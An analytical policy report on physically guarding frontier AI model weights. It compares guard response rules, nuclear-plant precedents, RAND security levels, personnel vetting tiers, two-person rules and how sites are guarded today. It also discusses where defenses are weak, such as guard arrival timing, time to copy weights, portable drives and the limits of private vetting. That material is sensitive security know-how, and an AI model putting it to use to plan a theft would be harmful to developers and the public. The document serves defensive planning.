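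The nuclear plant figure of ten responders is a poor guide to what an AI site needs, partly because the consequences of an attack are so different. Plant guards exist to prevent damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, which could spread radiation, and they can achieve little if they arrive after the damage is done. At an AI site, guards who arrive late may still catch a thief on the way out, which suggests that a data center could manage with fewer. But plants put their vital equipment behind at least two barriers and have detection zones along the perimeter, and the owner bases the number of responders on that layout. Ten people would be spread much more thinly over a sprawling campus that wasn't designed to withstand an armed attack. Neither arrangement protects against attack from the air.

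The regulations also give plant owners a "design basis threat", an attack that every plant must be able to defeat, so owners can size their forces to match. Thiergart and colleagues plan for RAND's OC5 attacker but don't estimate how many people it might send. Without that estimate, a developer can calculate how quickly its guards would arrive but not whether they would win.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner decide how many its plant needs to defeat the design basis threat. Owners could also rely partly or entirely on the police or other armed responders from outside, but would need the Commission's advance approval to rely on them entirely.

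Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the plan in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He argued that other priorities could delay local police, and that they lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. His first objection follows from the timing rule, since a plant that replaces an on-site team with one across town needs walls and doors that delay intruders longer, or has to detect them sooner. The proposal seems to have still been pending in late October. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

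The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the designers of today's reactors didn't plan for security from the start. In data centers as in reactors, building in features that delay attackers costs money mainly once, while each guard post takes five salaries every year. But an owner can safely replace guards with walls only if the result can be tested against a defined attack. The Commission's proposal would keep that test, with at least one full mock attack a year at each plant, although each guard would have to take part only once every three years instead of annually.

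### When the intruder only has to copy or plant something

Thieves also have to leave the site with the data, which gives the guards more time. If thieves need four minutes to reach the machine and guards need five to get there, the guards arrive too late to protect it. But if the thieves need another three minutes to leave the site, the guards have two minutes to catch them with the data.

Thieves would also need time to copy the weights. At an assumed rate of one gigabyte a second, copying would take 23 minutes for the four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and 93 minutes for the full version. Thieves who had set off an alarm on the way in would probably still be copying when the guards arrived, even under the 15-minute rule. But they could take a portable drive that already held the weights without copying anything, so a site should keep few such drives and encrypt them all.

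The reactor rules include a precedent for guarding something portable. Plants that use mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, must have an armed officer watch over fresh fuel when it arrives and when workers move it. That officer can't count as one of the ten responders while doing this. The fuel is a reasonable parallel for the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues expect to carry between protected sites, since the danger comes when the material is being moved and a guard standing next to it needs no response time. However, no plant has ever come under these provisions, and the Commission now wants to drop them.

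Guards answering an alarm won't know whether they face thieves or saboteurs. Closing the exits may be the best response to thieves, but the best response to saboteurs is to go straight in. A team large enough to split up can do both, while two guards have to choose. This is a better argument for a force of around ten than the nuclear minimum is.

Planting a device is the hardest case for a response force because the intruders need very little time inside. If they leave before the guards arrive, the device is already in place and the guards find an empty room with nothing missing. Finding it quickly then depends on whether anyone treats the alarm as a reason to examine the equipment. ICD 705 helps here by requiring staff to assume that every alarm is an unauthorized entry until they have resolved it. However, a quick walk through the room would probably miss a small device, and under the weekly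 inspections in RAND's SL5 benchmark it could stay in place for days.

Examining every machine after every alarm may not be practical. ICD 705 allows one false alarm every 30 days in each separately controlled part of the alarm system, so a campus with 30 such parts could average one false alarm a day and still comply. People who find nothing day after day will start to look less carefully.

Recorded video would let developers reserve the full examination for alarms that warrant it. Nuclear plants must be able to replay what happened at the perimeter before and after each alarm. ICD 705 discourages cameras in the alarm system and, because they might capture secrets, requires special approval and safeguards for them. A developer could place cameras to cover the approaches and the outside of the vestibules, to show whether anyone had gone in.

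## Vetting and clearing the people allowed inside

Fences, alarms and response teams protect a site from intruders, but employees, repair technicians and guards enter every day with permission, and no sensor can detect that one of them has taken a bribe. A site with ten armed responders and careless hiring may therefore be easier to rob than one with two guards and a small, well-vetted staff.

RAND scored insider recruitment on the same scale as armed attacks, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent).

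| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Planting a candidate is mostly something a state would do, and checks at hiring are the natural defense. A criminal syndicate can also bribe or extort people who were honest when they joined. Checks at hiring do little to prevent this, so a company also has to keep monitoring people it has already approved.

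Guards and maintenance staff need to be vetted as carefully as engineers. A guard knows where the cameras point and may be the one who decides whether an alarm is real. An electrician or cooling technician has a legitimate reason to carry tools near the machines. Even the US defense industry, with decades of vetting experience, seems to have a gap in how it checks such workers. *New Paper Addresses Identity Gaps in High-Impact Support Roles* (2026), from INSA, an association of intelligence and security organizations, concerns support workers who hold no clearance but could do serious harm. INSA wants a government-led working group to identify these jobs and match identity checks to the access each job gives.

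### How RAND's requirements rise

At SL1 and SL2, RAND calls for security training but no vetting. SL3 adds background checks on all employees and "extensive screening" every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND doesn't define extensive screening. By comparison, the SL5 Task Force would rescreen even its most trusted people only every 13 months, and the US government reinvestigates people in nuclear weapons posts every five years.

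SL3 also includes training employees to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but in most cases nobody is known to have noticed anything. RAND based this part of SL3 partly on an insider threat guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), CISA has updated that guide for the first time since 2020.

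A rule that applies only to employees may not cover the guards, because SL3 allows an outside security firm to provide them. RAND covers them indirectly by requiring any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material to match the developer's own security.

SL4 has two insider threat programs. The first follows the US government's National Insider Threat Policy and covers everyone who can use the company's internal network or code. The second covers people with direct access to the weights and should match the Personnel Reliability Program, the US military's scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons. The second program would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also proposes occasional integrity tests. It is unsure how well they predict misconduct, but reports that at least some kinds deter it.

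SL4 also bars third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. This complicates maintenance because a developer would have to train its own repair staff or remove broken machines from the area before a manufacturer's technician could repair them. Read strictly, the ban would also exclude a contractor's guards.

At SL5, no one may be alone with the system, however senior or well vetted. RAND says the protection must equal that for Top Secret compartmented information but doesn't need government accreditation. This exemption is easier to apply to buildings than to people, because a company can check its own walls against government specifications but can't issue a government clearance. Without official help, it can only imitate the clearance process.

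### What a reliability program checks

The manual that RAND cites is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). A clearance concerns whether someone can be trusted with secrets. The program adds a judgment about whether that person is fit to do a dangerous job now. One named official, the certifying official, makes the decision after considering:

- a background investigation and clearance, normally completed within the past five years, at Top Secret level for "critical" positions and Secret for "controlled" ones
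- health records, which trained medical staff screen, with a mental health consultation if they see a need
- the personnel file and anything known locally about the person's conduct
- a personal interview
- drug tests
- evidence that the person can do the technical work

The checks continue after approval. The certifying official must frequently observe the people approved, who must report their own problems and their colleagues'. They also agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. People in certain command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests. If illness, medication or short-term stress might affect someone's work, the official can suspend them for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting proceedings to remove them.

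Much of the screening in the military's Personnel Reliability Program is meant to keep an unwell or intoxicated person away from a nuclear weapon, which is less relevant to preventing the theft of a file. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) points out that the program's suitability factors omit foreign influence and foreign preference, which the security clearance guidelines include. This matters little to the military because everyone in the program already has a clearance. A developer that copied the program without requiring a clearance would not screen for foreign influence or preference, the concerns that matter most for model weights.

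The program is a better model for deciding whom to cover. The Department of Defense bases coverage on access, so it includes crane operators and drivers who handle weapons but leaves out clerks and cooks who never get near them. At Army sites with nuclear material, the program covers armed guards, the people who control entry and those who monitor the alarms, but not armed responders who have no day-to-day guard duties. A developer could likewise vet its gate guards and alarm monitors as closely as some of its engineers, and its reserve responders less closely.

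### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the company to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The company reviews these assignments every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks; account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
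| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and references | More intensive again | Give notice of travel; accept that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

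Everyone completes a disclosure form called the "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses for clearances. They are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, so the levels differ mostly in how deep the checks go. A promotion to more sensitive work or a warning sign from monitoring also triggers a new screening.

Section 3.6 of the draft, on personnel, has no rule that names guards, but it assigns a level to every position, including theirs. A guard at the outer fence could presumably have a low level, but one who enters a Red Zone unescorted needs SenL-5, the same as someone who handles the weights. The nuclear program is more flexible because it lets people with access but no technical knowledge hold the lower, "controlled" grade. The stricter rule may be justified for AI, since stealing a drive takes far less skill than misusing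 a warhead.

Everyone else, even those who hold SenL-4, needs a constant escort who holds SenL-5, and the company logs what visitors do. An escort who can't tell a genuine replacement network card from a doctored one can stop a technician from wandering off, but not from installing the doctored card.

Red Zones include every access point to the protected network, even in a city office. Read literally, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would therefore require every researcher at such a desk to have either SenL-5 or an escort all day. A developer could end up giving SenL-5, its highest level, to hundreds of people, even though that level is meant for custodians of the weights. A revised rule in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, from June 2026, mentions only unescorted access to "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems that work with the weights directly. The entry rule would be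 much more practical if it were narrowed in the same way.

### Why a second person

People inside a Red Zone need the highest level of vetting because they can touch the machines, and the makers of today's AI chips don't claim that the chips can withstand physical attacks. The second person is there in case the vetting has failed. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve critical operations on the weights. They call this especially important because private vetting is limited.

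Suppose that vetting leaves a 1 percent chance that any given person is working for an attacker, and that these chances are independent. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people, direct access on an isolated network to 50, and access through a channel with capped output to 100. For groups of those sizes, the chances are:

| People with access | At least one is compromised | At least two are compromised |
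|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The 1 percent figure is hypothetical, but the pattern would be similar for any small percentage. A two-person rule helps most when the group is small. To defeat it, two compromised people would also have to be on duty together, which a company can make less likely by rotating the pairs. The Department of Defense never pairs two people with only interim certification.

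The weakest assumption is that custodians are compromised independently of each other. A state that has recruited one custodian will look for a second, and the first can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. The figures in the last column are therefore probably too low for a determined attacker. People who have worked together for years also tend to stop checking each other, and a second person who looks at a phone while the first one works adds very little protection.

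### What a private employer cannot find out

A company can verify degrees, talk to references and search court records. It can also hire a private firm to screen employees. Asia Financial, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in 2024 that several firms were offering this service to US companies worried about Chinese espionage.

The US government can use more information than an employer can when vetting someone. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law on continuous vetting, agencies must combine public and commercial information with government records and watchlists. If an applicant lists a foreign business contact, an agency may already know that the contact works for an intelligence service, while an employer sees only a name.

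Employers may also struggle to keep their inquiries confidential. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Employers there that commission certain background reports must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the US law and policy site Just Security. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

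These gaps are worst against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. An ordinary check may well expose a thief with a criminal record, but an intelligence service that plants a candidate will choose someone with a clean history or fabricate that history. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest approximation of a government clearance that private companies can feasibly achieve, and leave open whether it is strong enough. The SL5 Task Force's revised rule sets out two options. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates people and decides whom to approve. This would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The second is the SenL system, which companies can run themselves but which would benefit greatly from government information.

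The government may help AI companies vet their staff. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists help with vetting among the aims. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. This would largely solve both problems, although the company would have to trust a judgment it couldn't examine.

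Government clearances also miss some spies. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who worked at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and Robert Hanssen, who worked at the FBI. Official vetting would probably lower the 1 percent in the example above, but a site would still need the second person.

### What AI companies have disclosed

In April 2026, US senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, published by Banks's office in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people have such access to the weights, and how that number has changed. The answers would help show whether the number at these companies is closer to 20 or to several hundred.

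The senators cited the conviction, earlier in 2026, of a Chinese national who stole proprietary information about AI development while working for Google. They wrote that a later indictment described Chinese state programs that offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space for bringing their knowledge back. The letter does not say that the employee took model weights, so the case is limited evidence about the people who guard or handle them, but it does show that an insider at a leading AI company could steal valuable material. Offers from such programs can also reach people years after they were hired, which supports the SenL-3 duty to report foreign contacts.

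OODA Loop's *OpenAI Clamps Down on Security After Foreign Spying Threats*, a summary of a 2025 press report, describes how OpenAI has also tightened security through biometric checks at its offices, isolation of sensitive information and a growing security staff. These measures limit where employees can go and what they can see, but they don't establish whether anyone outside the company is pressuring them.

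### Cost and delay

The strictest measures mainly require more staff time. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, as assumed earlier, keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five employees. The rule against working alone raises that to about ten, and escorts add more. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

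RAND proposes having researchers run experiments through software that never lets them copy the weights, so that far fewer people need the kind of access that calls for the deepest vetting. This seems the best reply to the cost objection, though it doesn't help with electricians and guards, who need to be near the machines regardless of the software.

Delay matters because the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the top level within six months. A company that started vetting only once it had decided to do so could easily have its buildings ready before its staff were vetted. To reduce the delay, the Department of Defense grants interim certification while an investigation is under way, and marks those people's passes so that guards know their status. Thiergart and colleagues also allow provisional access with extra safeguards. But if two people with provisional access can't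 work together, a site needs a core of fully vetted staff before it can use any provisional staff.

Vetting people in advance would help more. According to the US government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, some people are found eligible for classified information long before they need it, and get access only when their agency decides they do. A developer could likewise vet likely custodians and guards years before it moves to SL5, though it would vet some people it never uses.

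### Foreign staff

Nuclear posts are open only to US citizens, according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. A developer that copied this rule would lose many of its best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly imposed something close to a ban on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. It required a license before the company could give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to Just Security.

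The case for excluding Chinese nationals is that China's government could pressure them. The senators' letter cites a 2025 report that found that people with family or money in mainland China are especially exposed to such intimidation. The risk is real, and it is a reason to offer those employees protection and an easy way to report threats. It is a weaker reason to exclude a whole nationality, because many Chinese nationals have no such exposure and some US citizens do. Montes and Hanssen were both Americans, so a citizenship rule would have let them in.

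Just Security recommends judging people by their travel, contacts and financial ties, with the deepest investigations for the few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards. US rules on military exports already allow some transfers on this basis, but a company may still need an export license for an individual employee, and there is no general exception for Chinese nationals. This approach also depends on records that may be hard to get from abroad. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

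### Employee rights

Reliability programs are highly intrusive. According to ClearanceJobs, the military must remove anyone who has a severe substance use disorder, has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, or has lost the certifying official's confidence. A private company that dismissed people for such reasons would probably face lawsuits. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring under California's and Illinois's privacy laws as another unsolved problem.

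Just Security proposes that Congress override the state procedures that get in the way, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Developers can reduce the harm by keeping that set small and by reassigning people instead of dismissing them when doubts arise. Workers also need a fair way to challenge decisions. The US Navy lets people appeal removal from the program, while the US Air Force lets them only request reconsideration.

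Fair treatment also makes vetting more effective. A custodian with gambling debts is a much smaller risk if the company knows about them, and people are unlikely to report their own troubles if they expect that doing so will end their careers.

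## How AI sites are guarded today

Frontier developers run their models in data centers that have guards, fences and cameras. When a developer rents space, the guards work for a cloud company or a landlord and protect every customer's machines. The developer mostly adds security for its own offices, staff and software.

### Guards at large data centers

Data center operators often spend 5 percent or less of their construction budgets on physical security, and the largest companies sometimes spend less than 1 percent, according to *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton 2025), a guide from a trade association for security companies. The guide's breakdown of a typical budget covers land, buildings, power and cooling but not computers, so security's share of an AI site's full cost would be even smaller.

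A small share of a construction budget can still be a lot of money. If a campus cost $10 billion to build, 1 percent would be $100 million, enough to pay the 49 guards in the earlier example for more than 13 years. But construction budgets pay for fences, gates, cameras and locks, while guards' wages normally come out of annual running costs. A low percentage is therefore a better guide to how long a building would delay intruders than to how many guards would respond.

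Some of the security equipment doesn't work as intended. Dunton describes cameras meant to recognize faces that were mounted 18 feet up, and missing parts that operators discovered only after the warranty expired. Builders usually supply the fences and gates while a security contractor supplies the alarms and cameras, and often nobody is responsible for making them work together.

Hurried construction adds to the problem. Operators open one data hall while builders are still working on the next, and some data centers start running before their perimeter systems do. A developer rushing to train its next model could easily have valuable weights in a finished hall while construction crews, vetted less closely than its own staff, come and go next door.

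Operators also want fewer guards on site, which according to Dunton is a main reason they buy new security technology. They are replacing fixed posts with video analysis, sensors, intercoms, robots and remote control rooms that cover many sites, and moving guards to more valuable tasks. The association's members sell such equipment, so they have an interest in saying that machines can replace guards. But the trend is probably real, since every round-the-clock post costs about five salaries a year.

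Under the timing rule, replacing guards with sensors can help or hurt security. Better sensors detect intruders sooner. Users report that video analysis cuts nuisance alarms by as much as 90 percent, which gives the remaining guards more reason to take each alarm seriously. But someone watching from another city can only lock doors and call for help. If the nearest guard or police officer is 20 minutes away, the cameras will record the theft without stopping it. Remote staff who can unlock doors need as much vetting as a guard at the gate.

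This way of guarding fits poorly with the SL5 Task Force's draft because ICD 705 restricts cameras in alarm systems. A developer renting a highly automated hall might have to get special approval for the cameras or install separate alarms.

Dunton's guide advises operators to agree on access procedures with the police, make sure their radios work together and rehearse emergencies, but it does not mention armed guards. Some operators may employ them without advertising it, but the guide gives no reason to think armed guards are normal at large data centers.

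### Who employs the guards

According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, customers can reach its main models directly from the company or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each cloud company is responsible for its own buildings, so the physical safety of Anthropic's weights presumably depends on at least three other companies and their guards. Google DeepMind's position is simpler because its parent company is one of these cloud providers.

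A developer that rents space can set security conditions by contract. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's stricter ASL-3 tier of protection, lists controls that outside partners must match, including multi-factor login, code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and simulated attacks. The list does not include guards, checkpoints or response times. The contracts may still cover them, and cloud companies have their own reasons to guard expensive machines, but outsiders can't tell how well they do it.

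The physical measures in Anthropic's 2025 report are for offices. They include layered security, monitoring, management of guests and secure destruction of storage media, and were meant to counter coercion of employees and break-ins to steal a laptop or hide a listening device. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 that went somewhat further. The company planned to sweep its premises regularly for intruders, search them for listening devices and have testers try to break in. These measures resemble those in RAND's SL3, although the plans don't specify whether "premises" includes rented data halls.

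Anthropic's Claude Gov models, made for national security work, probably have much stronger physical protection than its other models. They run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work from an accredited network. In February 2026, the best Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best model at the time. Anthropic doesn't describe the guards there, but the arrangement shows that a cloud company can run fairly recent commercial weights in a system approved for classified information. It is a weaker precedent for training, which needs far more machines and gives researchers much closer access to the weights.

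Anthropic is now building its own data centers, which will give it more control over how they are guarded. An owner can choose the guard company, limit the number of entrances and decide whom to search on the way out. It also has to pay for all of this itself, whereas a cloud company can spread the cost over many customers. Anthropic gave the new data centers as its reason for adding data center physical security to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, on October 19, 2026. It aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements on a longer security list by July 1, 2027, though it warns that its goals may change.

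According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned earlier in 2026 to build a very small prototype of research under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October, it reported that it had put most of its effort into testing how much isolation would slow its work, and had not focused on the physical controls.

This order of work is reasonable because a company can buy guards and fences from experienced suppliers, but no supplier can tell it how well its own researchers would cope with an isolated network. In May, Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. However, searches, escorts and a rule against working alone would also slow researchers down, so a test that leaves them out will underestimate the burden of the highest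 levels of security.

### Which attackers developers plan for

Anthropic intended the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025 to stop activists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights. It included state hackers only if they used broad methods that didn't single out the company. It excluded states that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Until that month, the policy had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

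Anthropic excluded much the same attackers in February 2026, but its explanation had changed. The 2025 policy left out states because Anthropic expected tests to show that the model added little to the harm those states could already do. The 2026 *Risk Report* explained that stopping nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than the company had made so far, which concedes that it probably couldn't prevent a state from stealing the weights.

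The company repeated these limits in its August report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. It also expected the problem to grow for three reasons:

- New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in quality.
- Models, and therefore attackers, improve faster than defenses.
- Developers are closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training a rival on its answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

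The first reason applies to guards as much as to software. Each new provider may bring another guard force that the developer did not choose, and a thief can target the weakest one.

Both of the 2026 reports list ten notable security controls, all of them for computers, networks and accounts. Anthropic counts physical attacks among the six main routes to the weights, and the ten controls are only a selection from a much larger program, so it may well have physical measures that it hasn't publicized. Still, the ten would do little against someone inside the building. Limits on outbound network traffic wouldn't stop an intruder from carrying out a drive. Another control rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, which should stop a hacker with a stolen password but might not stop an intruder at an approved site. Anthropic also left its caveats on six of the ten controls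 out of the public version, as ai.rud.is points out.

The definition of a sophisticated insider doesn't make clear whether it covers guards. A cloud company's guard or repair technician may be able to touch a machine that holds the weights without having an account on it. If "access" includes physical access, these people are sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic doesn't claim to stop. If it means only permission to use the system, they are ordinary insiders, whom ASL-3 should stop. The second reading is more demanding because Anthropic would have to rely on controls at buildings it doesn't run.

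According to the August report, no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers that Anthropic excludes. That includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose full security Anthropic presumably can't inspect. The claim is plausible, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5, and a competitor that had since done so would have reason to advertise it. The biometric checks and isolated systems that OpenAI reportedly introduced in 2025 are also consistent with the claim, since they would help against ordinary thieves as well as spies.

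### What published standards cover

Developers often point to security certificates as evidence of good practice. Anthropic has passed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, two common checks on how companies protect information. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examines these and other widely used standards and finds that none was designed for training AI models. A valid certificate can therefore be weak evidence that a site could protect weights from a foreign government.

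The foundation, a US think tank, assumes that the attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders, both of which Anthropic excludes. It studies the simplest case, a data center that one company owns and uses only for training. Even there, it finds large gaps. Engineers save regular checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a fault, and each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Existing standards don't adequately cover who can reach these copies. A training site may therefore have many more targets for guards to protect than a site that runs one finished model.

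The foundation's executive summary lists physical security among the gaps. It warns that physical attacks, and attacks on the equipment that controls power and cooling, matter more when the adversary is a state. Its specific criticism is that standards rarely deal adequately with stray signals except in classified buildings. It does not discuss guards. Its short-term recommendations cover storage, management networks, incident planning and adapting existing government controls, so a developer that followed all of them might still be no better defended against an armed break-in.

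In July 2026, NIST published a draft on the same subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers to find threats that NIST's existing security guidance for supercomputers does not cover. It names state-sponsored attackers, industrial spies and insiders, and counts autonomous AI agents as insiders. The proposed defenses include constant checks on users and devices, chips that keep data encrypted during use, and human approval for critical actions such as releasing a model.

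The draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson write that complete security must also consider the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff, but they leave these to a related project. It makes sense for different experts to write the rules for physical and computer security, but a company could follow the whole draft without posting a single guard.

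The two halves will be hard to separate, because some threats in the draft depend on who can get into the building. Guo and Tomlinson warn, for instance, that tenants who share infrastructure face risks including physical tampering. In a shared building, guards have to admit technicians who work for other customers, and a valid badge for one company's racks may get someone within reach of another's. A developer can reduce this risk with locked cages or a separate room, or by renting the whole building. The Foundation for American Innovation's single-owner case largely avoids the problem, so its findings may not apply to rented space.

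Companies don't have to follow NIST's draft, which was open for public comment until late September. But *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST guidance has become mandatory through federal contracts. If NIST's related project produces rules for buildings and staff, they could become mandatory for AI developers in the same way. Until then, RAND's benchmarks and the SL5 draft address guarding weights more directly than either 2026 study of data center standards.

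### Present practice on RAND's scale

The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and from the data center industry in general, so it supports only a rough placement.

| Level | Signs that practice meets it | Missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guarded cloud data centers; office security; technical blocks on storing Anthropic's weights outside its security perimeter | Whether every copy at every developer stays on guarded servers |
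| SL3 | Anthropic's plans for sweeps and break-in tests; a second employee must approve access to weights | Two barriers on every route into each data center; protection against insiders who can reach the weights |
| SL4 | Anthropic's prototypes of isolated environments | Protection against targeted state operations; guards on every route at all times |
| SL5 | Anthropic's inventory of the controls that extreme security would need | Armed guards; regular inspection of every device; a ban on working alone |

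The safest estimate is that AI sites are guarded at SL2. RAND considers a standard cloud provider's guards sufficient for that level, and the industry's move toward cameras and remote control rooms does not suggest that large providers leave their buildings unguarded. Some sites may well meet parts of SL3 already, since a big campus could easily have a staffed gate and a locked lobby between the road and the machines.

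Anthropic's claims about attackers suggest a similar security level. The attackers it claims to protect against include organized crime and terrorist organizations, which belong to the class that SL3 should stop. That class also includes insiders with access to sensitive systems, but Anthropic excludes insiders with access to the systems that process weights. By its own description, the company therefore falls short of SL3 on insiders, however good its guards are. It could still be well above SL2 in other respects, since it reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 new controls and has presumably improved since then.

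A site can also be better guarded than the developer's overall level suggests. The Claude Gov versions in Amazon's Top Secret cloud may have protection close to what RAND recommends for SL5, but that protection doesn't cover Anthropic's other models. A thief who wants the company's best model can try an ordinary data hall instead.

Anthropic itself recommends a higher level, RAND's SL4, for all developers, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company should be trying very hard to do at least what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic might reply that a developer that on its own paid for SL4 would fall behind less careful rivals. This is a serious objection to isolated networks and strict limits on researchers, but a much weaker objection to guards.

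Anthropic could hire most of the guards for SL4 after its own data centers open. Moving a loading dock or closing off a surplus entrance would be harder at that point, so the physical security goals it set in October will be most useful if the architects have them before designing the buildings.

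## Proposals for government or military protection

A developer can buy much of the guarding that SL4 calls for. For SL5, RAND concluded that implementing every measure would likely require help from the national security community, but it didn't specify what kind. That help could mean a briefing about foreign spies or a company of soldiers guarding the facility, and people who agree that the state should be involved often have very different arrangements in mind.

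### Four degrees of state involvement

The state can take part in protecting a site in four ways, each of which gives it more control than the one before:

- advice and threat intelligence, where agencies warn a company about attackers and recommend or test defenses
- clearances and inspection, where the government also investigates staff, sets security rules and checks that the company follows them
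- government guards, where police, federal officers or soldiers protect a site that a company owns and runs
- a government site, where the AI work moves to land or buildings that the state controls

When the government only advises or inspects, the company still hires its own guards, who can provide serious armed protection without soldiers. At US nuclear power plants, for example, the owners provide the armed responders, and federal regulators set the requirements and test whether the plants meet them.

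RAND's SL5 benchmark does not require government guards. The measures in it that a company would struggle to provide alone concern people and information, such as counterintelligence support for staff and protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues also focus on people when they suggest that developers may need the government's help, and they mention three possible routes: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the SL5 draft, adds joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The government help described in these sources amounts to advice, clearances and inspection.

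The case for government or military protection depends on attacks that private guards can't stop. RAND's list has one clear example, a military takeover. Whether that risk justifies soldiers at a data center depends on how likely a foreign government is to send troops and whether soldiers would deter an attack better than the threat of retaliation already does.

### Aschenbrenner's military-base standard

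Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for much heavier state involvement. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls for data centers with no outside network connection and with physical security "on par with most secure military bases". He lists what that would include:

- cleared personnel
- physical fortifications
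- a response team on site
- extensive surveillance
- extreme access control

Researchers would work in SCIFs, the secure rooms that ICD 705 covers. They would accept constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave their jobs. The National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body would keep testing the systems by trying to break into them. The NSA handles US signals intelligence and helps protect government networks.

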